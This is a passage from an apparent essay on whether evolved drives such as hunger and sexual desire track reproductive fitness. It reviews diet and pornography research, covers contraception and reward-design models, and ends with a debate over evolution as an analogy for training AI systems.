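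*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the UPDATE trial, which tested whether processing still matters when people follow official advice on healthy eating. The researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight hospital staff in England, nearly all of them women. Each was to eat a minimally processed diet for eight weeks and an ultra-processed one for another eight, with a four-week break between them. Both diets met the British guidelines and provided about 4,000 kcal a day.

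Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Even the ultra-processed diet was probably healthier than what they normally ate. Before the trial, they got 67 per cent of their calories from ultra-processed food, 17 per cent from sugar and 37 per cent from fat. That is less sugar than the Hadza eat, and a similar mix of sugar and fat to the Jarawa diet.

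Other trials have had mixed results. Dicken and colleagues describe one by Hamano and others in which participants gained weight during a week on either diet, but gained 1.1 kg more on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial by Preston and others in which 43 young men ate each diet for three weeks. They did not consume significantly more energy on the ultra-processed diet, and their weight differed between the diets only because they lost weight on the other one.

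No trial has lasted nearly as long as it takes people to become obese. The longest diets lasted eight weeks, and the largest trial had about 55 people, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*.

### Why people eat more of it

The simplest explanation is that people judge a meal partly by its bulk, and processed food has more energy per gram. Participants in the 2019 trial averaged about 2,960 kcal a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2,490 on the unprocessed one. Their food and drink contained 1.36 kcal per gram on the first diet and 1.09 on the second, so they consumed a similar weight on both, about 2.2 kg a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2.3 kg on the unprocessed one.

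Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. Pontzer and colleagues estimate the Hadza diet at 1.46, so the unprocessed meals were less energy-dense than the food of these foragers. They also cite an average of 1.65 across eight small-scale societies, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The ultra-processed meals were less than one standard deviation above that average, whereas a gull's egg of twice the normal volume would be about 13 standard deviations above the average egg. Energy density may help explain why people eat more, but that of the ultra-processed meals isn't far outside the range that people in small-scale societies encounter.

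Researchers disagree about how well people adjust their intake to the energy density of food. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports that people compensate poorly when the energy density of a meal is secretly changed. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* reanalyses the meals from Hall's trial and argues that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals.

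Eating speed is another possible explanation. Soft food is easy to chew and swallow, so people may eat a lot of it before they feel full. Hall's participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, taking in 17 more kcal per minute.

*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of eating speed by comparing two ultra-processed diets. Forty-one adults in the Netherlands spent two weeks eating foods with textures that slow eating and two weeks eating foods with textures that speed it up. The diets had the same energy density, and the researchers matched them for how much people liked the food. Participants ate 369 kcal less per day on the slow diet.

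Over two weeks, that difference adds up to about 5,200 kcal, the energy in roughly 0.56 kg of body fat. Participants lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow diet, although their body weight did not differ between the diets. The slow diet also had a smaller share of its calories from fat (22 per cent against 33 per cent), but the analysis did not attribute the effect to this.

Protein may also matter. People on Hall's two diets ate almost the same amount of protein, and all their extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. If people keep eating until they have had enough protein, they will eat more on a diet with a slightly lower proportion of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the difference in calories.

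Some researchers blame the combination of fat and carbohydrate. In the Knowable Magazine interview, Pontzer says that processed foods combine sugar, salt and fat in ways that never occur in nature. The claim is about single foods, since the Efe and Jarawa get plenty of both sugar and fat over a day. Milk is an exception because it contains both, though adult foragers rarely drink it. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues found that people bid more money for snacks containing both fat and carbohydrate than for equally liked snacks with the same calories but mainly one or the other. That fits the idea of a supernormal food, but the study measured how much people want a snack, not how much they eat over weeks.

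It is unclear whether processing itself has an effect. People ate very different amounts on Forde's two diets, though both were about equally processed. UPDATE found a difference between diets that followed the same nutritional guidelines, but its ultra-processed diet was denser in energy, tasted better to participants and came in branded packaging. To isolate processing, researchers would have to match diets for energy density, texture, protein and taste, and the processed diet might then differ little from the other.

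### Eating more or moving less

People in rich countries are less active than foragers, so obesity might come mainly from inactivity. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. It estimated their energy use with doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which these leave the body show how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and hence how much energy they burn.

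People in richer populations burned more energy in total because they were larger. Adjusted for body size, total energy use was about 6 per cent lower in the richest populations than in the poorest, but the energy people used for activity did not fall significantly. Lower energy use could account for at most about a tenth of the increase in body fat that goes with economic development, so food is the more likely cause.

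In the 25 populations with dietary data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet. But the study didn't measure food intake or change over time, so it can't show that the food caused the extra fat. Activity might still matter in another way, for example by helping people match their appetite to their needs.

### Sweetness without sugar

Non-caloric sweeteners separate sweetness from energy more cleanly than any processed meal does. Sucralose activates the same taste receptors as sugar but provides almost no energy. Sweetness was an imperfect sign of energy even before people made sweeteners. The fruit of the West African climber *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, for example, contains a protein that tastes far sweeter than sugar.

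Mice can learn to tell sugar from an artificial sweetener. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues offered mice one bottle of sugar solution and one containing the sweetener acesulfame potassium. The mice drank about equally from both at first, but within two days they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Sugar in the gut activates a nerve pathway to the brain, and the sweetener does not. When the researchers silenced neurons in this pathway, the mice no longer developed the preference. Mice therefore have a second cue, from the gut, which they use to correct the cue from taste.

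People do not seem to make up fully for the energy missing from sugar-free drinks. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues assigned 641 children to a daily 250 ml drink, either sugary or sugar-free, for 18 months. The sugar-free group gained 6.35 kg on average and the sugar group 7.37 kg. If the sugar-free group had eaten enough extra food to replace the sugar, the two groups should have gained about the same.

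A calorie-free sweetener would have wasted a hungry forager's time, but the missing energy may be an advantage for a well-fed child. A food cue is therefore not necessarily harmful, even when the nutrient it used to signal is completely absent.

### Supernormal food or constant plenty?

To test whether processed food is a supernormal stimulus, researchers would have to offer people a choice between processed snacks and the natural foods that foragers prize most, such as fresh honeycomb. The diet trials instead gave people one diet at a time and measured how much they ate.

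The trials had mixed results on how much people liked the food. Hall's participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* concludes that the trial did not confirm that processed food is unusually palatable. In UPDATE, participants rated the flavour of the minimally processed diet lower, and ten people dropped out while eating it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. But participants also disliked having to prepare the minimally processed food, so convenience may have contributed.

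Abundant food alone could explain some obesity. Foragers may eat honey for a month, but they then go months without much of it, and they have to climb and endure stings to get each hive. An appetite for as much honey as possible would rarely do harm under those conditions. If shops sell sweet food cheaply all year, people eat rich meals more often than in the ancestral range, even though each meal may still be within it. Carved figures of very fat women, up to 35,000 years old, suggest that some people became obese long before factories or farms existed.

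Abundance can't explain the gap in Hall's trial, though, because both diets were free and practically unlimited, and people still lost weight on one of them. The evidence fits weak stop signals better than an irresistible taste, which would be closer to the gull's preference for large eggs. Food that is dense and easy to swallow delivers more energy before a person feels full. Bulk and chewing would once have been fairly good signs of how much energy a person had eaten, particularly on a diet like that of the Hadza, who eat 80 to 150 grams of fibre a day, compared with about 20 in the United States.

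This explanation attributes the failure more to a broken link than to an extreme cue, so Barrett may be right about the mismatch but wrong about the mechanism.

### Harm to health and harm to reproduction

Obesity contributes to more than 4 million deaths a year worldwide, according to McGrosky and colleagues. It is much harder to show that modern food makes people leave fewer descendants, because heart disease and type 2 diabetes often do their worst damage after people have had all their children.

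Selection can even favour a taste that shortens life. Lieberman and colleagues note that cravings for salt, sugar and fat may spread despite harming long-term health, if they increase reproduction overall. In the forager and subsistence-farming groups that Pontzer and colleagues review, only about 60 per cent of newborns reach age 15. Selection could therefore have favoured a drive that helped children survive a hungry season, even if it considerably raised their risk of illness at 65.

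Late-life disease affects fitness, because grandparents in these societies help their grandchildren to grow and survive. As an invented example, suppose a woman with two children dies early of heart disease, and each of her four grandchildren is therefore one percentage point less likely to survive. She has 0.04 fewer surviving grandchildren on average. A grandchild carries half as many of her genes as a child does, so the loss is equivalent to 0.02 children, or 1 per cent of her reproduction. Selection could act on a loss of that size over thousands of years, but industrial food has existed for only about two centuries.

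Modern food also has benefits that could raise fitness. McGrosky and colleagues found that people in richer populations are taller and have more muscle and other lean tissue, and they attribute much of this to healthy growth. The net effect on fitness depends on how these gains compare with any infertility or early death that the same diet causes.

In Preston's trial, men had lower levels of follicle-stimulating hormone, which helps regulate sperm production, after eating the ultra-processed diet. Three weeks of hormone measurements can't show whether the men will father fewer children, so the evidence for harm to health remains much stronger than the evidence for a loss of reproductive fitness.

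## Do pornography and contraception separate sexual desire from reproduction?

Both pornography and contraception let people satisfy sexual desire without having a child. Contraception prevents pregnancy without changing the desire or the partner, whereas pornography replaces the partner with images. Barrett counts pornography as a supernormal stimulus, and *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* explains that it tends to offer better sexual stimuli than a person is likely to meet in real life.

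Even a picture of an ordinary naked body separates sexual desire from reproduction, since nobody can conceive a child with a picture. Pornography is a supernormal stimulus only if it draws a stronger response than a real partner does, perhaps by showing exaggerated bodies or an endless supply of new ones. It counts as a failure of the drive only if it reduces the number of children people have. Otherwise it may be as harmless as a gull chick pecking at a knitting needle.

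### Bodies beyond the natural range

Researchers have most often studied the waist-to-hip ratio, a woman's waist circumference divided by her hip circumference. Men in many countries prefer a low ratio. *Perceived Waist-to-Hip Ratio Predicts Attractiveness, Age, and Parity Judgments* gives the usual evolutionary explanation, that the ratio indicates a woman's age and how many children she has had. If this preference worked like the gull's preference for large eggs, men would keep finding lower ratios more attractive, even ratios lower than any real woman's.

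*Assessment of Waist-to-Hip Ratio Attractiveness in Women* (Kościński, 2013) tested this with 40 Polish men. Each man moved a slider through 26 silhouettes with waist-to-hip ratios from 0.60 to 0.85 and stopped at the one he found most attractive. He did this six times, with figures of different weight and realism. Young Polish women normally have ratios between about 0.64 and 0.85. The men's average choice was between 0.69 and 0.73, depending on the series, and only 29 of their 240 choices were below 0.65, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

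Breast size is a better candidate for a supernormal preference. Marković and Bulut (2017) found in *Attractiveness of the female body* that both sexes preferred female body parts that were more feminine than those they judged average. For *Tendencies Toward Supernormality/Subnormality in Generating Attractive and Unattractive Female and Male Avatars*, Marković and Bulut (2023) asked 101 students in Belgrade to build the most attractive and most unattractive bodies they could by adjusting six body parts on a computer figure. The most attractive woman typically had larger breasts and buttocks than the default figure, but the students rarely chose extreme sizes. For the most unattractive woman, female students used both very large and very small breasts, while men mostly used very small ones.

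The men's choices resemble Staddon's asymmetry, in which selection acts against mistakes in only one direction. But not choosing very large breasts as the least attractive doesn't show that the men preferred them. The default figure is also a weak standard. Ten people, including the two researchers, agreed that it looked average, but the researchers found no published measurements of breasts or buttocks to compare it with, so a size above the default may be common among real women. In *Stereotypical and Actual Associations of Breast Size with Mating-Relevant Traits*, raters found large breasts slightly more sexually attractive than average ones, but otherwise about equally attractive.

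These preferences look more like the limited peak shift in Hanson's pigeons than like the gulls' response to giant eggs. Exaggerated bodies also do not seem essential to pornography's appeal. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* (Sculley and Watkins, 2022) cites research showing that male users are particularly drawn to amateur material.

### Novelty on demand

Supporters of the supernormal view put more weight on how people watch pornography online. *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* argues that video arouses people more than other pornography or fantasy does, that they respond more strongly to material they choose, and that they can click to a new scene to keep their arousal high.

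The argument about novelty draws on the Coolidge effect, in which a male that has stopped mating with one female starts again when a new one appears. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* lists rats, voles, cats, sheep and hamsters among the animals that show it. The effect could help a male father more offspring by mating with more females, but sexually exhausted male rats transfer no sperm when they mate again. They may instead benefit by dislodging a rival's semen plug, which would reduce the rival's chance of fathering the litter.

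Men also respond to novelty. Banca, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards*, describe an earlier experiment in which men found an explicit film less arousing each time they watched it. A new film restored their arousal to its original level but did not raise it further, whereas a supernormal stimulus would be expected to. Novelty may therefore affect men through its constant availability, even if each new image draws only an ordinary response. In an hour online, a man can see more naked strangers than a forager was likely to see in years.

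In a popular 2012 talk, "The great porn experiment", Gary Wilson claimed that this endless novelty is addictive and makes men less responsive to their partners. Sculley and Watkins tested a short-term version of the claim. They asked 123 heterosexual men to rate photographs of five women's faces and bodies, then showed them a one-minute slideshow of pornographic actresses. Each man saw the actresses either clothed, nude or having intercourse. He then rated the first five women again, along with five new ones. The table gives the average ratings after the slideshow, on a scale from 1 to 7.

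| Slideshow | Familiar women | New women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed | 4.17 | 3.88 | 0.29 |
| Nude | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.06 |
| Intercourse | 4.04 | 3.91 | 0.13 |

After the pornographic slideshows, the men rated the familiar women higher than the new women by a smaller margin, as Wilson's claim would predict, but they never rated the new women higher. The margin may mean little, because the researchers had matched the two groups' faces for attractiveness, but not their bodies, though this doesn't affect comparisons between slideshows. Nude pictures had no such effect on 82 homosexual men, so sexual arousal probably explains the effect in the heterosexual men.

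Sculley and Watkins found that pornography made no difference when they compared each man's ratings of the same women before and after the slideshow. Ratings of familiar faces hardly changed, and ratings of familiar bodies fell by 0.13 points whether or not the actresses wore clothes. Wilson's supporters could fairly reply that a minute of still pictures is a poor substitute for years of video, and that the familiar women were strangers rather than the men's partners.

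A direct test would offer people a choice between pornography and a willing partner, as Tinbergen offered birds a choice of eggs. None of these experiments included that choice, so they cannot show that pornography is the stronger stimulus.

### Compulsive use

Some researchers regard heavy pornography use as an addiction and explain it as a response to a supernormal stimulus. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* argues that unending stimulation helps explain why some users cannot stop, and compares them with Tinbergen's birds, which it describes as abandoning their own eggs for artificial ones. The classic tests mostly measured which egg a bird chose first, so they only weakly support the comparison.

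Supporters also point to brain scans. *Internet and Pornography Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a study in which people who watched more pornography had a smaller right caudate, a part of the brain involved in reward. Pornography could have caused this difference, but people with a smaller caudate might also be more inclined to watch it.

Banca and colleagues compared 22 men who used online pornography compulsively with 40 other men. In each trial, a man chose between a familiar picture and a new one, with an even chance of winning £1 either way. The compulsive users chose the new picture more often when it showed an undressed woman. But each man saw the same pair of sexual pictures 20 times, so the new picture soon became familiar too. The comparison also can't show whether a taste for novelty led to compulsive use or resulted from it.

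Even *Online Porn Addiction*, a review that takes the addiction model seriously, acknowledges that most of the data come from small samples of heterosexual men tested only once. It argues that behavioural addictions are harder to study than drug addictions because researchers can model only the latter in animals. The World Health Organization now recognizes compulsive sexual behaviour as a disorder, but classes it as an impulse control disorder rather than an addiction.

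Compulsive pornography use can be a serious problem however it is classified. *Problematic pornography use and psychological distress* followed 4,363 American adults for a year, and Dolan (2025), in *Problematic porn use remains stable over time*, reports that those with problematic use tended to continue it and to have more anxiety and depression. But compulsive use is poor evidence that pornography is a supernormal stimulus. Such a stimulus should affect most members of a species, as large eggs affect most gulls, and it need not make any of them addicted. Banca and colleagues estimate that compulsive sexual behaviour of all kinds affects 2 to 4 per cent of young adults.

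### Does pornography replace sex?

*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* (Sommet and Berent, 2023) is the largest study to follow pornography users over time. The researchers recruited 105,453 French-speaking adults through a popular YouTube comedy channel, and 21,898 completed at least two of three yearly questionnaires. They compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so lasting differences between people could not produce the results.

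When men's pornography use rose by one standard deviation, their sexual functioning fell by 0.10 standard deviations and their confidence as a sexual partner by 0.08. Their female partners' satisfaction fell by 0.23, although that figure comes from only 1,002 people in couples. When women's use rose by the same amount, their functioning rose by 0.07 and their confidence by 0.08.

Sommet and Berent consider a causal effect plausible but think men who give up pornography may see only marginal improvement. Trouble in a man's sex life could also lead him to watch more. *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions* describes a study of 1,052 Dutch adolescents in which pornography use predicted lower sexual satisfaction and lower satisfaction predicted more use.

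Couples who enjoy sex less do not necessarily have it less often. PsyPost's *Study suggests pornography use is common for partnered individuals* describes a daily diary study in which couples were more likely to have sex on days when the woman used pornography, and less likely on days when a man with a female partner used it. On those days, his partner also reported less desire. Some men may have used pornography because their partners were not interested that day. If so, they were substituting it for sex that was unavailable, whereas gulls chose large dummy eggs even when other eggs were within reach.

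People in several rich countries now have sex less often than earlier generations did, and some writers blame pornography. Sculley and Watkins cite an analysis of representative surveys in which Jean Twenge and colleagues found that pornography did not account for the decline. The decline was steeper among people who watched none, though those people may differ in other ways, such as religion or health, that could hide an effect of pornography. Some heavy users do withdraw from sex, but PsyPost's *Frequent pornography use does not always indicate a problem, new study suggests* reports that frequent use was associated with withdrawal only when the use was also problematic and negatively motivated.

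None of these studies counted children. Studies of couples also miss people whom pornography has discouraged from looking for a partner, and any effect on births may be largest among them. Researchers could compare birth rates in similar places that got fast internet at different times, but they would have to separate the effect of pornography from those of online dating and working from home. AIBM's *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States 2026* (2026) still describes a pressing need for representative samples and studies that follow people over time.

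### Why a desire for sex used to be enough

Contraception separates sex from reproduction by design. Before it existed, people could have children without wanting them. Allen Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2001 that a single act of intercourse at a random time in a woman's cycle leads to pregnancy about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, a couple who have sex once a week have about an 80 per cent chance of conceiving within a year. A contraceptive that prevents 99 per cent of conceptions lowers that chance to under 2 per cent.

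Sexual desire produced pregnancies, but children also needed years of care, so selection favoured other drives too. Attachment between partners could keep a father nearby to help, and parents respond strongly to a baby's face and crying. These parental responses begin once there is a baby, so they do little to make a couple conceive one.

Many people also long for children they do not yet have. Gary and Sandra Brase found in 2012 that this "baby fever" depends on people's good and bad experiences with babies and on what they would have to give up. The desire for children is therefore real, but it competes with other desires. Where regular sex already led to pregnancy, a stronger wish for children would have added few births, so selection would have favoured it less strongly.

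### Births and their limits before modern contraception

Most sex in ancestral conditions could not have produced a child, because women were often pregnant, nursing or outside the fertile days of their cycle. In the earlier notation, *α* was therefore high, but *c* was low. Sex with a pregnant partner did little harm and may have strengthened the couple's bond. A desire that ignored fertility could work well as long as couples also had sex at fertile times. Contraception can prevent conception at those times too, so a couple can now act on the same desire and have no children.

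Nursing spaced births without anyone planning it, because frequent nursing suppresses ovulation. Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman reported in 1980 that mothers among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, nursed several times an hour during the day. Their births were nearly four years apart.

People also limited births deliberately. John and Pat Caldwell reported in 1977 that Yoruba couples in Nigeria traditionally abstained from sex for two years or more after a birth. The Yoruba were farmers, so their customs are only indirect evidence about earlier foragers. The Book of Genesis already mentions withdrawal.

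Infanticide broke the link between sexual desire and reproduction after birth. In 1984 Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reviewed ethnographic records of 60 societies and found mentions of it in 39. Common reasons for killing a baby were that it was deformed, was a twin, was born too soon after a sibling, or had no father to support it.

Sex therefore never corresponded exactly to surviving offspring. But limiting births did not necessarily reduce fitness. A mother who had to carry and nurse two infants at once might lose both, and Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated in 1986 that intervals of about four years left !Kung women with the most surviving children. Later researchers disputed the calculation. If it is roughly right, a reluctance to have another baby too soon could have increased fitness more than a wish for as many births as possible.

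### Which is the better example?

That reluctance could still serve fitness today if smaller families left more descendants in the long run. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants up to 2009. People who had fewer children had richer and better-educated descendants, but fewer of them, so limiting births reduced fitness, at least in this population.

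Contraceptives only partly explain small families. French birth rates were already falling around 1800, when couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. These couples must have wanted fewer children, or later ones. Modern contraception made it much easier to act on that wish without giving up sex.

Contraception is a better example than pornography of a drive failing outside the conditions it evolved in, and writers on AI often use it. People who use contraception have ordinary sexual desire, and contraception certainly prevents pregnancies. The Swedish evidence shows that having fewer children can reduce fitness over several generations. Researchers have not yet shown that people prefer pornography to a willing partner or have fewer children because of it.

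Sexual desire used to affect fitness together with nursing, parental care and decisions about when a family could raise another child, so contraception does not show that desire alone once matched fitness. People can now satisfy the desire for sex while postponing children indefinitely, and their wish for children is often too weak to make up for the births they postpone or avoid.

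## Would a drive for fitness itself have done better in ancestral conditions?

If existing drives matched fitness almost exactly in ancestral conditions, a drive for fitness itself would have helped an animal very little, because hunger and sexual desire already led it to nearly the same acts.

Selected drives could have been the best available even if they led animals to lose many offspring. A drive for fitness might have done no better, because the animal could not work out which acts would leave more descendants. A reed warbler that cared only about its descendants would still struggle to tell a well-matched cuckoo egg from its own.

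### When another reward produces more fitness

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program learns which actions bring it the most reward. Programmers often reward exactly what they want the program to achieve. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) separate the reward from the goal. A fitness function, *F*, scores the program's whole life from outside, while the program itself receives a reward, *r*, which corresponds to an animal's inborn likes and dislikes.

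To find the best reward, the researchers try many candidates. For each candidate *r*, they put the program into environments drawn at random from a fixed set, let it live out its life in each, and average its fitness *F*(*h*), where *h* is the history of a life lived with that reward. The best reward is the one with the highest average. A reward that matches fitness directly is one of the candidates, so the best reward cannot do worse than that one. The simulations show how much better another reward can do, and why.

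In one simulation, a bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world built from experience, but the model doesn't account for where the bird has just looked.

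Birds rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms in their lives. After a bird eats its first worm, its model predicts that the same spot may hold another, so the bird returns, finds nothing and tries again. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of a worm there, but never to zero, and the model predicts no worms anywhere else. The new worm is always in another corridor, so the bird can stay stuck for the rest of its life.

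The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave a small weight (0.147) to eating and a large one (0.989) to novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so it was zero for an immediate repeat and close to 1 after a long gap. Birds with this combination ate 408.7 worms, compared with 60.5 for birds that moved at random, because they kept searching the corridors.

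That is still well short of what was possible. If the corridors join only at their left-hand ends, a bird needs five or six moves to get from one worm site to another. A bird that remembered which ends it had checked would need about 8.7 steps per worm, including the step spent eating, and could eat about 1,150 worms in its life. A reward for eating would be enough for a bird that had this memory and planned well. The taste for novelty partly makes up for the lack of memory and planning.

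A short life can have the same effect as poor planning. In another simulation, the program has to find two boxes on a larger grid, open one and eat the food inside before it escapes. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards made hunger slightly less unpleasant when the program opened a box. Programs with this reward kept opening the empty boxes, learned the way between them and were ready when food appeared. Programs rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box and ate less. Singh and colleagues point out that with a long enough life in a stable world, a simple reward for eating would have led to the best behaviour.

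Fitness in these simulations is the amount of food eaten, so a reward for fitness corresponds to hunger in an animal. The results compare hunger alone with hunger plus curiosity, and do not directly test a desire for descendants. But descendants arrive much later than food, so they should be even harder to learn from. The researchers also held each program's way of learning and planning fixed, whereas selection could have improved the bird's memory as well as its tastes.

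### When beliefs about survival are poor

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion with a model simple enough to solve by hand. An animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a risky meal. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it refuses. It estimates both probabilities from what it observes.

An animal values survival at 1 and the meal itself at *y*. If *p* is its chance of surviving if it eats and *q* its chance if it doesn't, it eats when *y* plus its estimate of *p* exceeds its estimate of *q*. An animal with a pure drive for fitness has a *y* of zero. Selection favours the *y* that leads to the most survivors.

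An animal that interprets its evidence correctly does best by giving no weight to anything except its expected number of descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that an organism that fully understood the world would do strictly better this way than by also valuing food or sex. An animal that misjudges its chances usually does better by giving some weight to other things as well.

In one of their examples, *p* varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one meal to the next, and the animal always judges it correctly. The value of *q* is always 1/3, but the animal has no useful information about it and guesses a random number between 0 and 1.

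The animal is undecided when its estimate of *q* equals *p* + *y*. Since the estimate can't exceed 1, this happens only when *p* lies between 0 and 1 − *y*, and the average *p* in these cases is (1 − *y*)/2. The best *y* makes eating and refusing equally good on average in these cases, so (1 − *y*)/2 must equal 1/3, which gives *y* = 1/3.

The table compares this animal with the simulated bird.

| Case | Values only the fitness outcome | Best added drive | Has the missing information |
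|---|---|---|---|
| Animal offered a meal (chance of surviving to reproduce) | 50.0% | 52.5% | 55.6% |
| Bird searching for worms (worms eaten) | 1.1 | 408.7 | about 1,150 |

An animal that ate at every opportunity would also survive 50 per cent of the time, so an appetite can be too strong as well as too weak. The best appetite raises survival by about a twentieth, and selection would strongly favour it over a pure drive for survival. But an animal with this appetite survives 5.6 per cent less often than one that knew *q*. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, that loss is about a thousand times the rough threshold at which selection outweighs chance, so even the best available appetite is not effectively exact.

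The animal in this example overestimates its chances without food, but Samuelson and Swinkels give another example in which the estimates of *p* and *q* are both right on average and selection still favours a dislike of the option. Selection depends on how wrong the animal is when it is nearly undecided, because a small change in its tastes alters its behaviour only then.

Selection could favour better beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder. If carrots improve health, genes for liking carrots can spread, however complicated the reason for the benefit. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects would require far more changes to the brain. People also could not learn the link between a particular nutrient and healthy births quickly enough to use it. This supports part of the complexity reading, but the complexity lies in the knowledge an organism would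 need to pursue fitness, rather than in the goal itself.

The model may also explain why people find it harder to resist food in front of them than food in a cupboard. A hunter can see whether game is plentiful and the route is dangerous, so it makes sense to leave the decision to hunt to the hunter's own judgement. It is harder to judge whether it is safe to skip a meal, because a famine can follow even many good years. Selection could therefore favour a special discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten.

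Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this inner conflict would have been useful to our ancestors, so it is not simply a result of mismatch. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that another apparent error, people's tendency to overestimate how much satisfaction a choice will bring, may also have solved an evolutionary problem. Both explanations are hypotheses, because the models show that such tendencies could have been useful but not that selection produced them for that reason.

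### Would counting grandchildren have worked?

A participant in a forum debate argued that a drive much closer to fitness would have done better even for our ancestors. The debate followed *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a post about training AI systems with human feedback. The post argues that evolution could not make people value inclusive fitness because early humans had no such concept. The participant replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', which would have been a very good proxy for fitness.

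The participant claimed that replacing all of a person's motivations with a "counter of grandchildren" would raise that person's fitness, especially today but "probably also in the ancestral environment". As evidence, the participant said that a love of books, comfort and status shapes a typical day far more than any thought of grandchildren, and that having a hundred of them sounds unappealing.

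It is easy to believe that a drive for fitness itself would do better than our evolved drives today. Someone who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would not use contraception to have a small family, and the Swedish evidence suggests that small families leave fewer descendants. The claim that such a drive would also have done better in ancestral conditions is harder to defend, particularly if it had to replace hunger, pain and fear as well. A baby has to suckle long before it can reason about descendants. People born unable to feel pain often suffer serious burns and joint damage, even when they know the dangers and want to avoid them.

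People also have too few grandchildren, and have them too late in life, to learn much from the number they have. Samuelson and Swinkels cite Arthur Robson's 2001 argument that people who valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. In an invented example, eating a certain food raises each child's chance of reaching adulthood from 60 to 66 per cent. A mother of six would then have on average 4.0 surviving children instead of 3.6, but chance typically shifts the number by more than one. To detect the difference by the usual standards of a medical trial, she would have to compare about a thousand children raised on the food with a thousand raised without it. Yet a gene that gave people a taste for the food could give them 10 per cent more surviving children, and would spread quickly.

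People can't learn from experience to avoid a danger that gives no warning before it kills them. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a deadly snakebite and otherwise nothing happens. A person who crosses it 1,000 times has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and learns nothing from the safe crossings. A poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill is more dangerous the first time, but survivors know to avoid it. An inborn fear is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms. Someone who wanted as many grandchildren as possible but had no inborn fear of snakes might reasonably conclude, after 200 safe crossings, that the swamp was harmless.

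People can also learn from others. A young mother could ask her own mother what to feed a child, and everyone knew that starving children die. Someone whose goal was to have more grandchildren could have used such knowledge when ordinary drives would have led them to a worse choice, for example by gathering food for a hungry grandchild instead of resting. The participant in the debate also conceded that ancestral humans may not have had the time or intelligence to work out things like how a friendship would affect their number of grandchildren.

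Suppose a person faces 1,000 equally important choices, and ordinary drives lead to the wrong act in 100 of them. Someone who instead chose whatever seemed likely to produce the most grandchildren might correct 20 of those mistakes. They would do better overall only if they made fewer than 20 new mistakes in the other 900 choices, an error rate below about 2 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these figures for ancestral people, but such a person would have needed to be very reliable on matters that hunger, pain and fear already handled well.

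A count of grandchildren would still be a proxy for fitness, as the post points out. It would include an adopted baby, who carries no special share of one's genes, and leave out nephews and nieces, who on average carry as large a share as grandchildren. If concern for this count replaced affection for other relatives, a person would let a nephew starve to give a grandchild a slightly better meal.

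A more plausible version of the claim is that our ancestors would have done better with a stronger wish for grandchildren *alongside* their other drives. Samuelson and Swinkels's model is compatible with this, because the animal with the best appetite values survival as well as food. But that wish could help only when people knew enough to act on it. In an example where the animal has no useful information about either choice, it does best with an appetite so strong that it always eats, and valuing survival doesn't change its behavior.

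The post's author thinks selection did give people some desire for surviving grandchildren. The participant disagreed, but one person's feelings about a hundred grandchildren are weak evidence about the species. The participant also inferred from the weakness of this desire that understanding a goal is not enough for evolution to make people pursue it. The author answered that people would also have needed to plan for grandchildren, carry out the plans and succeed more often than people who didn't plan, and that genes would have needed to affect how strongly they planned. If such planning tended to fail, its absence is weak evidence about whether selection could have given people the goal.

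### Can proxies drift without a change of environment?

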